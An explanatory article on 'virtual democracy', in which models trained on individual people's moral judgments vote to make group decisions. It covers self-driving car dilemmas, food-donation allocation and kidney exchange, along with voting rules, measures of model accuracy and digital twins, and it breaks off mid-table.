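# Can an AI system represent a group's ethics by combining models tuned to each member?

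## What is being proposed, and what would count as success?

Computer programs already help settle questions with a moral side, such as which patient gets a donated kidney or which food pantry gets a donation of bread. A program that helps a hospital or charity with such questions acts for members who disagree about what it should do.

One proposal is to give each member of the group an individual model, a program that learns from that person's moral judgments and predicts how they would judge a case they have never seen. When a new case comes up, the models' predictions stand in for the members' own judgments, and a fixed procedure turns the predictions into one decision. The resulting system, called the combined model, acts for the group. It will certainly produce decisions, but it is harder to say whether they represent the group's ethics.

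### The steps, and why anyone wants them

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose a method with four steps. First, they ask each member to choose the better of two options, a few dozen times. From each person's answers, they learn a model of that person's preferences over all the options the person might ever face. They then merge the models into a summary of the group's preferences. Finally, when a real case arises, they use the summary to predict how the members would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule. They apply the method to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom such a car should spare. The vote happens only if every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled the matter.

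*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a version without the merging step and gives the whole approach its name. Virtual democracy automates decisions by letting models of individual people vote in their place.

The main attraction is saving time. Ideally the members would be asked about each decision, but that isn't practical. Kahng and colleagues worked with a non-profit that must pick a recipient for each incoming food donation, and its donors, volunteers and staff cannot vote on each one. In medicine the time pressure can be worse. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who, at 3 a.m., half asleep and with no time to look at charts, had to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. Ethics committees work in better conditions, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out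 that members rarely have time to read everything and may listen more willingly to some colleagues than to others.

Voters face a similar problem. They choose between candidates who each offer a bundle of policies, partly because judging the policies one at a time would be too much work. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies whether a digital twin, a language model that uses one person's data to answer as that person, could do some of that work.

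The approach also has a philosophical appeal. A programmer who wants to build ethics into a machine from general principles has to pick the principles, and moral philosophers have not agreed on any. Noothigattu and colleagues think that aggregating people's opinions on particular dilemmas lets the machine act without that agreement. The disagreement then shifts to whom to ask and how to count their answers.

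The idea is about ten years old. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) connected machine ethics with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective choice. They worried that a system that only adds up preferences may reach an outcome that follows no ethical principle, so they wanted the principles to enter separately, for instance as hard constraints on what the group may choose. They did not propose that models of people should vote.

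A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) made the actual suggestion in a parenthesis in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that where people disagree, an AI system need not dictate one true answer. It could use some aggregate of people's values, for example by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote", or only the values that everyone shares. The rest of the paper is mostly about game theory and training a program to label actions right or wrong. In their survey of the field, *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) listed this paper among the frameworks for a single agent's ethics, not the collective ones.

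Conitzer and colleagues also hoped that the aggregate might be morally better than any individual, because the other members would outvote one person's peculiar mistakes. But a mistake that most members share would win the vote.

### Ana, Ben and the scarce drug

Suppose a hospital committee has one course of a drug and several patients who need it. The committee is considering three policies: treat the youngest patient first, treat the sickest first, or hold a lottery. From best to worst, Ana ranks them lottery, youngest, sickest, and Ben ranks them youngest, sickest, lottery.

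The full list of members' rankings on one case is the profile. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes a profile and returns one group ranking or choice. (Writers on voting usually call it a voting rule.)

Majority vote here compares the options two at a time and ranks one above the other if more than half the voters do. Ana and Ben both rank treating the youngest first above treating the sickest first, so majority vote does too. They disagree about how a lottery compares with each of these. Majority vote therefore rules out treating the sickest first, but it doesn't decide between treating the youngest first and holding a lottery.

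The Borda count uses more of each ranking. An option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With *m* options, a first place is worth *m* − 1 points and a last place is worth zero.

| | Points from Ana | Points from Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lottery | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sickest first | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Youngest first, Ben's favourite, wins because Ana ranks it second, while Ben ranks her favourite last. With the same rankings, one respectable rule gives the committee a decision and another leaves it deadlocked. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem established that no rule is free of faults, so somebody has to choose one and defend it.

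Virtual democracy involves a true profile, which contains the rankings Ana and Ben would give if asked, and a predicted profile, which contains the rankings their models give. The system has access only to the predicted profile.

### What it means to tune a model to a person

An individual model can be very simple. Noothigattu and colleagues score each option with a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of victims and their ages, and learn the weights from a person's comparisons between options. Newer proposals fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. For Ana, the examples would be judgments she has already made.

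However, one person seldom supplies enough examples to train a whole model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls a separate model for each user infeasible for this reason, and describes methods that keep one shared model and add a small set of parameters for each person. Most of "Ana's model" may then be shared with everyone else, with only a small part specific to her.

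Developers commonly tune language models to human judgments without making a separate model for each person. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. A bigger gap between two answers' scores should mean that a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

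This approach pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to all of them. Halpern and colleagues point out that if people disagree because their values differ, this already aggregates their preferences, even if no one chose it for that purpose. They show that in an idealised case, with unlimited data and a score for each answer that can take any value, the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from Ana and Ben would again put youngest first. A developer who rejects individual models therefore still faces the problem of combining people who disagree. Individual models have the advantage of making the rule for combining them explicit, so Ana can object to it.

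That advantage depends on what the developer combines. The developer can have each individual model rank the options in a new case and then apply an aggregation rule to the rankings, or can merge the models beforehand into one that answers alone. Kahng and colleagues explain the choice by the number of voters and the time available. The food charity has few voters and little time pressure, so its system can consult every model on every donation. A self-driving car has to decide in a fraction of a second, and with 1.3 million voters, Noothigattu and colleagues had to merge the models first, which may have reduced accuracy significantly.

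They also prove that, once their kind of summary exists, almost any reasonable voting rule picks the same winner. This helps computationally, but the rules agree because merging the members' models has already settled the disagreement. If Ana wants to know why her lottery lost, she has to find out how the models were merged, and the merged model no longer contains a ranking that is recognisably hers.

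### Wanting something and judging it right

Much work on AI representatives concerns tastes. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), two people, Alice and Bob, make a joint decision, such as how to spend an evening. A single number represents each person's preference, and the team's decision is the average of what their AI representatives propose. Averaging is reasonable in this case. If Alice wants a quiet night and Bob wants a party, dinner with a few friends gives each of them something, and neither thinks the other is mistaken.

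Ana, by contrast, is saying that a lottery is right, rather than that she wants one, so she thinks Ben is wrong. Her reason may be that every patient has an equal claim. A compromise such as a lottery with extra tickets for the young might seem to both of them to have no principle behind it.

Moral judgments also depend on things that a list of outcomes leaves out. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with the trust game. The first player may give up part of $100, and the experimenter triples that part and passes it to the second player, who decides how much to return. Many people feel it is wrong to keep everything after a generous gift. They feel this because of what the first player did earlier, and a model given only each player's final amount of money cannot represent that.

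The data will not always show whether a choice reflects a taste or a moral judgment. A pairwise comparison records which option Ben chose, but not whether he chose it because he thinks young patients have the stronger claim or because he has a young daughter on the ward. Even an honest moral answer can be misread. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg let participants in their kidney survey flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, and suggest that a flip may show that the participant saw no significant difference between the two patients. But Ana might see large differences and still flip the coin on principle.

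### Three conditions

A combined model can represent a group's ethics only if each individual model judges as its person would. Gudiño-Rosero likewise treats sufficient accuracy about the individual as a precondition for an agent to extend anyone's participation. Even a small error can change the group's result. Suppose Ben's model reverses one pair, placing lottery above sickest. The lottery now earns a point from him, and the Borda count ends in a tie between lottery and youngest at three points each, even though neither member has changed their mind.

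"As its person would" is also ambiguous. People answer differently when the wording or order of the questions changes. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a system meant to mirror human judgment would have to copy these effects, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the second kind, with models that predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. This target is appealing but much harder to check, since nobody can observe what a fully informed Ben would say. They suggest giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their answers shift, but say they have not tested all of these ideas.

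The combination also has to treat the judgments defensibly. There may be no correct rule, but somebody should be able to give Ana a reason for the chosen rule other than liking its result. Kahng and colleagues offer one kind of reason, which is that a good rule should usually give the same output on the predicted profile as it would on the true one. This is a sensible requirement for a system that runs on predictions, but it cannot be the only one, because a rule that always chose the lottery, whatever anyone thought, would meet it perfectly.

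Finally, the group needs a reason to accept the result as representing it. That reason can be missing even if Ana and Ben have flawless models and both think the Borda count is fair. Ana may never have agreed to let a program cast her vote. The patients may ask why the committee's values count and theirs do not, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that expert committees often hold different values from the community that pays for the hospital. Kahng and colleagues treat the vote the members would have held as the ideal that the system approximates. That helps only if the group would have accepted such a vote, and an ethics committee normally meets to discuss a case before voting.

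How demanding this last condition is depends on what the system is for. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to keep making the decision. If the model's answer matches the surgeon's at 3 a.m., he can be more confident, and if it differs, he has a reason to reconsider. Advice he can overrule needs much less authority than a decision that binds the whole committee.

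## How have such systems been built so far?

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built a combined model for self-driving cars, another for food donations, and a closely related system for kidney exchanges. All three learned from pairwise comparisons. Their individual models are far simpler than the language models in newer proposals, so it is possible to trace a person's answers through to the group's decision.

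### Self-driving cars: 1.3 million people, one set of weights

The Moral Machine website showed each visitor 13 dilemmas per session, and in each one the visitor chose which of two groups would die. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 of these choices, from 1,303,778 people.

They described each option with a list of 23 numbers, called a feature vector. The numbers record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many victims there are in total, and how many there are of each of 20 character types, such as a pregnant woman, a male athlete or a dog. Each person's model is a list of 23 weights, one for each feature, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features.

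People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the model has to allow for some randomness. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgment in 1927. It assumes that a person's impression of an option varies each time they consider it, following a bell curve centred on the option's score. The person chooses whichever option seems better at that moment. If β is the person's weight vector, and *x* and *z* are the feature vectors of the two options, then

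P(*x* chosen over *z*) = Φ(β · (*x* − *z*))

Here β · (*x* − *z*) is the gap between the two scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Each bell curve has a variance of ½, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 1.) Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If someone's weights are −0.4 for each victim and zero for everything else, an option that kills one person scores −0.4 and an option that kills three scores −1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that this person will choose the option that kills one about 79% of the time.

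The researchers fitted each person's weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. If the person chose *x*ⱼ over *z*ⱼ in question *j*, the quantity to maximise is

L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β · (*x*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ))

This function is concave, so a computer can maximise it efficiently, even 1.3 million times. The researchers then averaged all the weight vectors. For each dilemma, the system scores every option with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

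Ideally, the merged model would reproduce the mix of rankings found across the individual models. There is no simple formula for that, so Noothigattu and colleagues matched people's average scores instead, and proved that averaging the weights is the best way to do so. However, average scores and majority votes can favour different options. Suppose one person's model scores option *x* 3 points above *z*, and two other people's models score it 1 point below. On average *x* is ahead by a third of a point, so the system picks *x*, although two of the three models favour *z*. In this model a 3-point gap means that the person's answers lean very consistently one way, which need not mean that they care more than the others. In a large group, averaging can also hide a minority whose weights differ from everyone else's.

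### Why the choice of voting rule makes no difference

The last step is supposed to be a vote, but the system can skip the count and choose the option with the highest average score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this option wins or ties for first place when the rankings generated by the merged model are put through any voting rule that treats all voters alike and is neutral and monotonic. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so if every voter swaps two options, the result swaps them too. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up in people's rankings cannot make it lose or turn a losing option into a winner. The Borda count has both properties, as do plurality voting, which counts only first places, and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats head to head.

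The proof works because the merged model gives every option a bell curve of the same width, and only the centres differ. If option *a* has a higher centre than option *b*, any ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Now suppose a rule picks *b* and rejects *a*. Moving the extra probability from each ranking with *a* above *b* to its swapped version only moves *b* up and *a* down, so a monotonic rule must still pick *b* and reject *a*. But the new profile is the old one with *a* and *b* exchanged, so a neutral rule must now pick *a*. A rule that is both monotonic and neutral therefore cannot pick *b* and reject *a*.

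Real groups do not have this symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, half the voters rank five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The Borda count picks *x*. If *u* and *v* become unavailable, it picks *y*, although neither *u* nor *v* was winning and no voter's ranking has changed. A car that faces a different set of options each time could therefore make decisions that look arbitrary. The merged model avoids this because it always picks the option with the highest score among those available.

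Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theorem to more voting rules and to weaker definitions of a better option, such as one that a majority prefers. They suggest that a designer can justify the system's decisions by citing the good properties of any of these rules, because if all the rules agree, the properties of each support the decision. However, this justifies only the final step, after merging has settled the disagreement. They also show that, for profiles in general, seven well-known rules can pick an option while rejecting one that a majority likes at least as well.

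### What the accuracy figures compare

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the merging step, which averages the individual models' weights, on 3,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, they compared the merged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

But both sides of this comparison are models, so the agreement could be just as high if every individual model misrepresented its person. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together, so the researchers could not check the system against that choice.

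To test the learning step, they simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They learned each voter's weights from a limited number of comparisons, and then checked how often a Borda count over the learned models picked the same winner as one over the true models. They also varied the set-up:

| Simulated set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
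| Same, but 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same as first, but 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Same as first, but 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The real users answered only about 14 comparisons each, and their models had 23 features. With fewer answers than weights, very different sets of weights can fit one person's answers equally well. The simulated voters also behaved exactly as the Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes, and real people may not. The models of individual Moral Machine users are therefore probably much less accurate than the models of simulated voters in the table. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out when the models are merged. They also point to later work that improved predictions on the same data by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, which lets everyone's answers inform each person's model.

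More data would not fix the choice of features. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should count in deciding who lives, and note that the options leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. The website also did not offer a lottery, so Ana, the committee member who wanted one for the scarce drug, could not have expressed her view there. The researchers describe their implementation as a proof of concept and tested it on recorded and simulated data rather than in a car.

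### Food donations: 23 models that vote

Two of the same researchers also worked on a system for people with a direct stake in the decisions. Kahng and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh. Its staff choose which organisations, such as shelters and food pantries, receive donations, and its volunteers deliver them. About 20% of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations. Nobody had intended this, but staff tended to think of places they had recently sent donations to.

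For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations on an algorithm to recommend recipients for donations. Twenty-three people each trained their own model, and 15 finished every session. The models used eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might indicate the race, gender or age of the people served and lead to biased answers.

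In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The researchers fitted the same Thurstone-Mosteller model as in the car system, interpreting each answer as an opinion about what would benefit society rather than the participant. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a simple weighted sum cannot represent. The researchers also tried more complex models, including one with squared terms that can represent this preference. It predicted people's answers slightly less well than the simpler model, probably because it had more weights to learn from the same small amount of data.

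In the second session, participants wrote their own rules, assigning points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. Finally, participants answered 50 new comparisons and saw their two models side by side, without being told which was which. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their written rule.

Across the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers, and the written rules matched 78%. Half of the learned models matched 90% or more. But one participant's learned model matched only 56%, barely better than chance, while the same person's written rule matched 80%.

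This test may favour the learned models because it uses the same kind of question they were trained on. One participant from a recipient organisation chose his written rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. If he was right not to trust them, the learned model represented his ethics less well than the rule did, even though it predicted his answers better.

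The method also affected what people said they valued. One employee thought about daily operations and gave a lot of weight to travel time when she compared organisations, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones decided while writing a rule that size should not matter at all, so the exercise helped to form the view that the model was supposed to record.

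When a donation arrives, each individual model ranks every eligible organisation, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants did not want everyone to have an equal vote. All but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role, so the researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed and divided each group's share equally among its members. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture by one of the system's designers, gives the size of each group, which makes it possible to work out what one person's model was worth:

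| Group | Number of models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee's model counted as much as the models of about eight donors combined. Participants, including the donors, reasoned that the staff understood the whole operation, while donors' involvement ended once the food left their doors. The people who would eat the food had no votes, partly because the recipient organisations often had no reliable way to contact them. Lee and colleagues planned to include them in a later version.

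Participants liked the Borda count, and some called it democratic, but this is fairly weak support because three of them had trouble thinking of any alternative. They were more definite about wanting a person to make the final decision. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at a particular place loves peaches and makes peach pies. The system shows a dispatcher the top twelve organisations and how each stakeholder group ranked them, and the dispatcher chooses.

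### Did it change the allocations, or people's trust?

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the human dispatchers. The algorithm gave the less-served half of the organisations about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the dispatchers. The Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality and 100 means that one organisation gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Food also went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

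Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so the more equal distribution alone does not show that the algorithm captured anyone's values. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because every participant's model gave priority to poverty and random choice does not. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the type of food but left out other constraints on real dispatchers, who may have to choose whichever recipient answers the phone. The researchers also did not ask the stakeholders to vote on these donations, so the test cannot show whether the combined model chose as they would have.

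In interviews, all participants said the charity's openness to different groups had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm. Eight of them came to see the charity more favourably, in some cases because they had learned how hard the decisions were. Staff also discovered that some colleagues favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than one employee had assumed.

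It is hard to know how much of this trust came from the individual models, because there was no comparison group and participants had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A volunteer also considered it fair, but she trusted the charity less after seeing from the models that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. She also wondered whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had.

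### Kidney exchanges: pooled judgments as a tiebreaker

A kidney exchange lets patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys swap donors with other patients. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public judgments to break these ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), first presented at a conference in 2018.

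The researchers asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics ought to matter, and chose age, drinking habits and general health from the answers. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients in every possible pair. The researchers pooled all the answers to give each type of patient a single score *p*. Under the Bradley-Terry model they used, the probability that someone prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). This method is related to virtual democracy but isn't an example of it, because it doesn't model individuals or hold a vote.

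In simulations, the tiebreaker left the overall share of patients matched at about 62%, but young, healthy patients who rarely drank now found a match nearly twice as often as older patients who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. Noothigattu and colleagues objected that a 90% chance of being preferred does not make one patient nine times as valuable as another. Freedman and colleagues had a partial answer, because the matches barely changed when they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. They advised against using their weights in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and medical staff.

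Pooling also hides disagreement. Some participants preferred a heavy drinker to an otherwise identical patient who rarely drank, but the pooled scores always favour the light drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) therefore estimates the distribution of people's weights and draws a new set from it each time a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, so minority views decide some of the ties. On average, patients who received kidneys placed higher in the sampled rankings than under the pooled scores, which is unsurprising because the algorithm used those same rankings to choose them.

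### What came afterwards

The food-donation project led to a working tool, but one without the voting. Food Rescue Hero, a non-profit whose software 412 Food Rescue uses, worked with Min Kyung Lee to identify the factors that matter in choosing a recipient. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the resulting tool, Suggested Nonprofits. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. Every dispatcher uses the same kind of ranking, and the description includes no individual models and no Borda count. All the participants' models had taken food insecurity into account, but when the description was written, the tool did not use data on food insecurity by neighbourhood because the data had gaps.

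In *People Over Algorithms*, written for Food Rescue Hero, Ridge says that the organisations that had received the fewest donations now receive twice as many as they did before the tool launched. That is encouraging, though some might have caught up without it. Ridge also insists that people should make the final decision, as the participants in 2019 had wanted. 412 Food Rescue has adopted other algorithms too. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one that deals with the uncertainty of relying on volunteers, which concerns what people will do rather than what they think is right.

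The original system is still the standard teaching example. Procaccia used the food-donation case to introduce Harvard students to virtual democracy in spring 2026, and all the results in that part of the lecture came from the 2019 study.

Researchers have continued to develop both ways of combining the models. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies groups that vote repeatedly. It learns a weight vector for each member so that a model can vote when that member is absent. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) instead merges people's weight vectors, using a new kind of average called the angular mean. It also describes a trade-off between the two approaches. A single merged vector applies the same rule to every case, whereas separate votes on each case can produce decisions that don't follow any consistent rule.

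Public consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh may be the closest thing to virtual democracy in regular use. Thousands of people submit opinions and vote on one another's, but nobody can read them all. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, report that these platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. They also found that models with similar accuracy on individual votes can lead to quite different conclusions about where the group agrees and which minorities support which opinions.

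Language models have made it possible to predict a person's answers without first turning every option into a list of numbers. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models generally predicted the volunteers' choices better than a rule based on their self-reported political orientation. Adding the models' predictions to a small random sample of people also gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted than the sample alone.

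## How well can a model stand in for one person's ethics?

An individual model should judge as its person would, but people don't always judge the same case the same way twice. If Ana's model disagrees with an answer she gave last month, the model may be wrong about her, or her answer may not have reflected how she usually judges. A fair test of the model has to allow for both possibilities.

### The same dilemma on ten different days

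*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers about who should get a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, comparing 60 pairs of fictional patients in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these pairs so that almost everyone would agree, and the other three to divide people.

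In the larger of the two studies, which had 52 usable participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time for the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time for the divisive ones. One divisive pair compared a patient who would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents with a patient who would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited two years longer. Some participants always answered such pairs the same way, while others' answers were close to random. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

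Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain these departures. They were also less consistent when the weights estimated from their answers gave the two patients similar scores. This makes them harder to model, because close calls are the most informative about where a person draws the line. Some participants may have been indifferent and so could switch without changing their minds, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would care who was chosen.

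The participants were mostly American and had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might have answered more consistently. But people also change their answers to other moral questions. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

Boerstler and colleagues also examined how this instability affects fitted models. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' choices across all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 73% of the time.

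That comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. Each single-session model learned from at most 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, so they were less noisy. The researchers also trained single-session models on imaginary participants who always followed a fixed rule, and even those models agreed only 89% of the time. So perhaps half of the disagreement between two models of a real person comes from having too little data, and the rest from the person.

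### Grading a model against someone inconsistent

The usual solution is to ask people the same questions twice. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when the question comes up again later. Dividing a model's accuracy by this number gives its normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (how often the model matches the person) / (how often the person matches themselves)

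For the widely used dataset *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 US participants 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. In a final round, they answered 88 of the questions again. To make a digital twin of each participant, the researchers put that person's other answers into a prompt for the language model GPT-4.1 mini and had it answer the 88 questions as that person.

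For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. For an answer on a scale, it is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's range. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Across all the tasks, the twins had an average accuracy of about 0.72, and people's consistency with their own earlier answers was about 0.82. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a normalised accuracy of about 0.88.

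The twins covered only a little over half of the distance between random guessing and people's consistency with their own answers. Their normalised accuracy was 0.88, but random answers already scored 0.72 (a raw accuracy of 0.59).

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Ana picks the younger of two patients 86% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions. If she is asked on two separate days, she will give the same answer 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time. A model that always picks the younger patient will match her 86% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.86 / 0.76 ≈ 1.13. It predicts Ana's answers better than her own previous answers do because it ignores the exceptions. Whether it should ignore them depends on whether they were noise or real doubt.

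### Rules that weights cannot express

Even a perfectly consistent person may be hard to model if the model has the wrong form. The car and food-donation systems scored each option with a weighted sum of its features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out whether people think this way (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). They asked each person to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, and then to talk through three choices between patients. The interviewees split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8 on the two choices taken from Boerstler and colleagues' difficult cases.

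Many interviewees liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, and some said they had been trying to do this, but their explanations often described something else. One interviewee thought losing a parent was an enormous loss whether it happened to one child or two, so it mattered only whether a patient had any dependents. A weighted sum of the number of dependents cannot represent this, because the second dependent has to add as much to the score as the first.

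Several people similarly counted waiting time only when it fell between five and ten years, the average survival on dialysis that the interviewers had given them. Others ignored any feature on which the two patients were nearly equal. One interviewee gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were close on everything else, and two thought dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A fixed list of weights can't represent these judgments, because in each case the importance of one feature depends on the values of others.

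Eight interviewees settled hard choices by a single feature, but they didn't all use the same one. Given the same two patients, one interviewee decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients.

More flexible models can handle much of this. Boerstler and colleagues used random forests, which combine many small decision trees, and matched participants' choices about 89% of the time. However, the models needed at least 300 answers per person, and it is hard to see how a random forest reaches its decisions. Keswani and colleagues think this matters because people want a system to share their reasoning as well as their answers. One interviewee complained that AI systems "don't have my thought process."

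A person's reasons determine what they would say about new cases. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought patients should answer for their past choices. Both groups could give identical answers to ordinary comparisons and have identical fitted weights. But they would disagree about whether to count past drinking against a patient who had certainly given it up for good.

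Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant, as they thought about their reasons. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't count, but then began using them as a sign of quality of life. A model trained on this person's opening answers would have learned an opinion that the person gave up during the interview. Another six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

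### Language models that know a person's history

A digital twin needs no fixed formula, because the language model works from what the person has said in ordinary words.

Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans this way in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each person for two hours, using questions from the American Voices Project, and the researchers put the transcript in the language model's prompt. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

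*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* first reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. Its revised abstract gives 83% for twins based on interviews, 82% for those based on survey answers and 86% for those based on both. Twins based only on demographic facts reached 74%, so the two-hour interviews added nine percentage points. The team now lists the paper as *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*.

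The twins did less well on other kinds of question, with normalised scores of 0.80 on a standard personality test and 0.66 on economic games (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*). The games are arguably the closest of the three to moral conduct, since such games often involve sharing money with someone or trusting them with it.

Many of the researchers behind Twin-2K-500 then gave their own twins a harder test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Earlier tests had relied on well-known surveys and experiments, whose results the language model might have seen in training. The researchers also varied how much the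 model knew about each person:

| What the language model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

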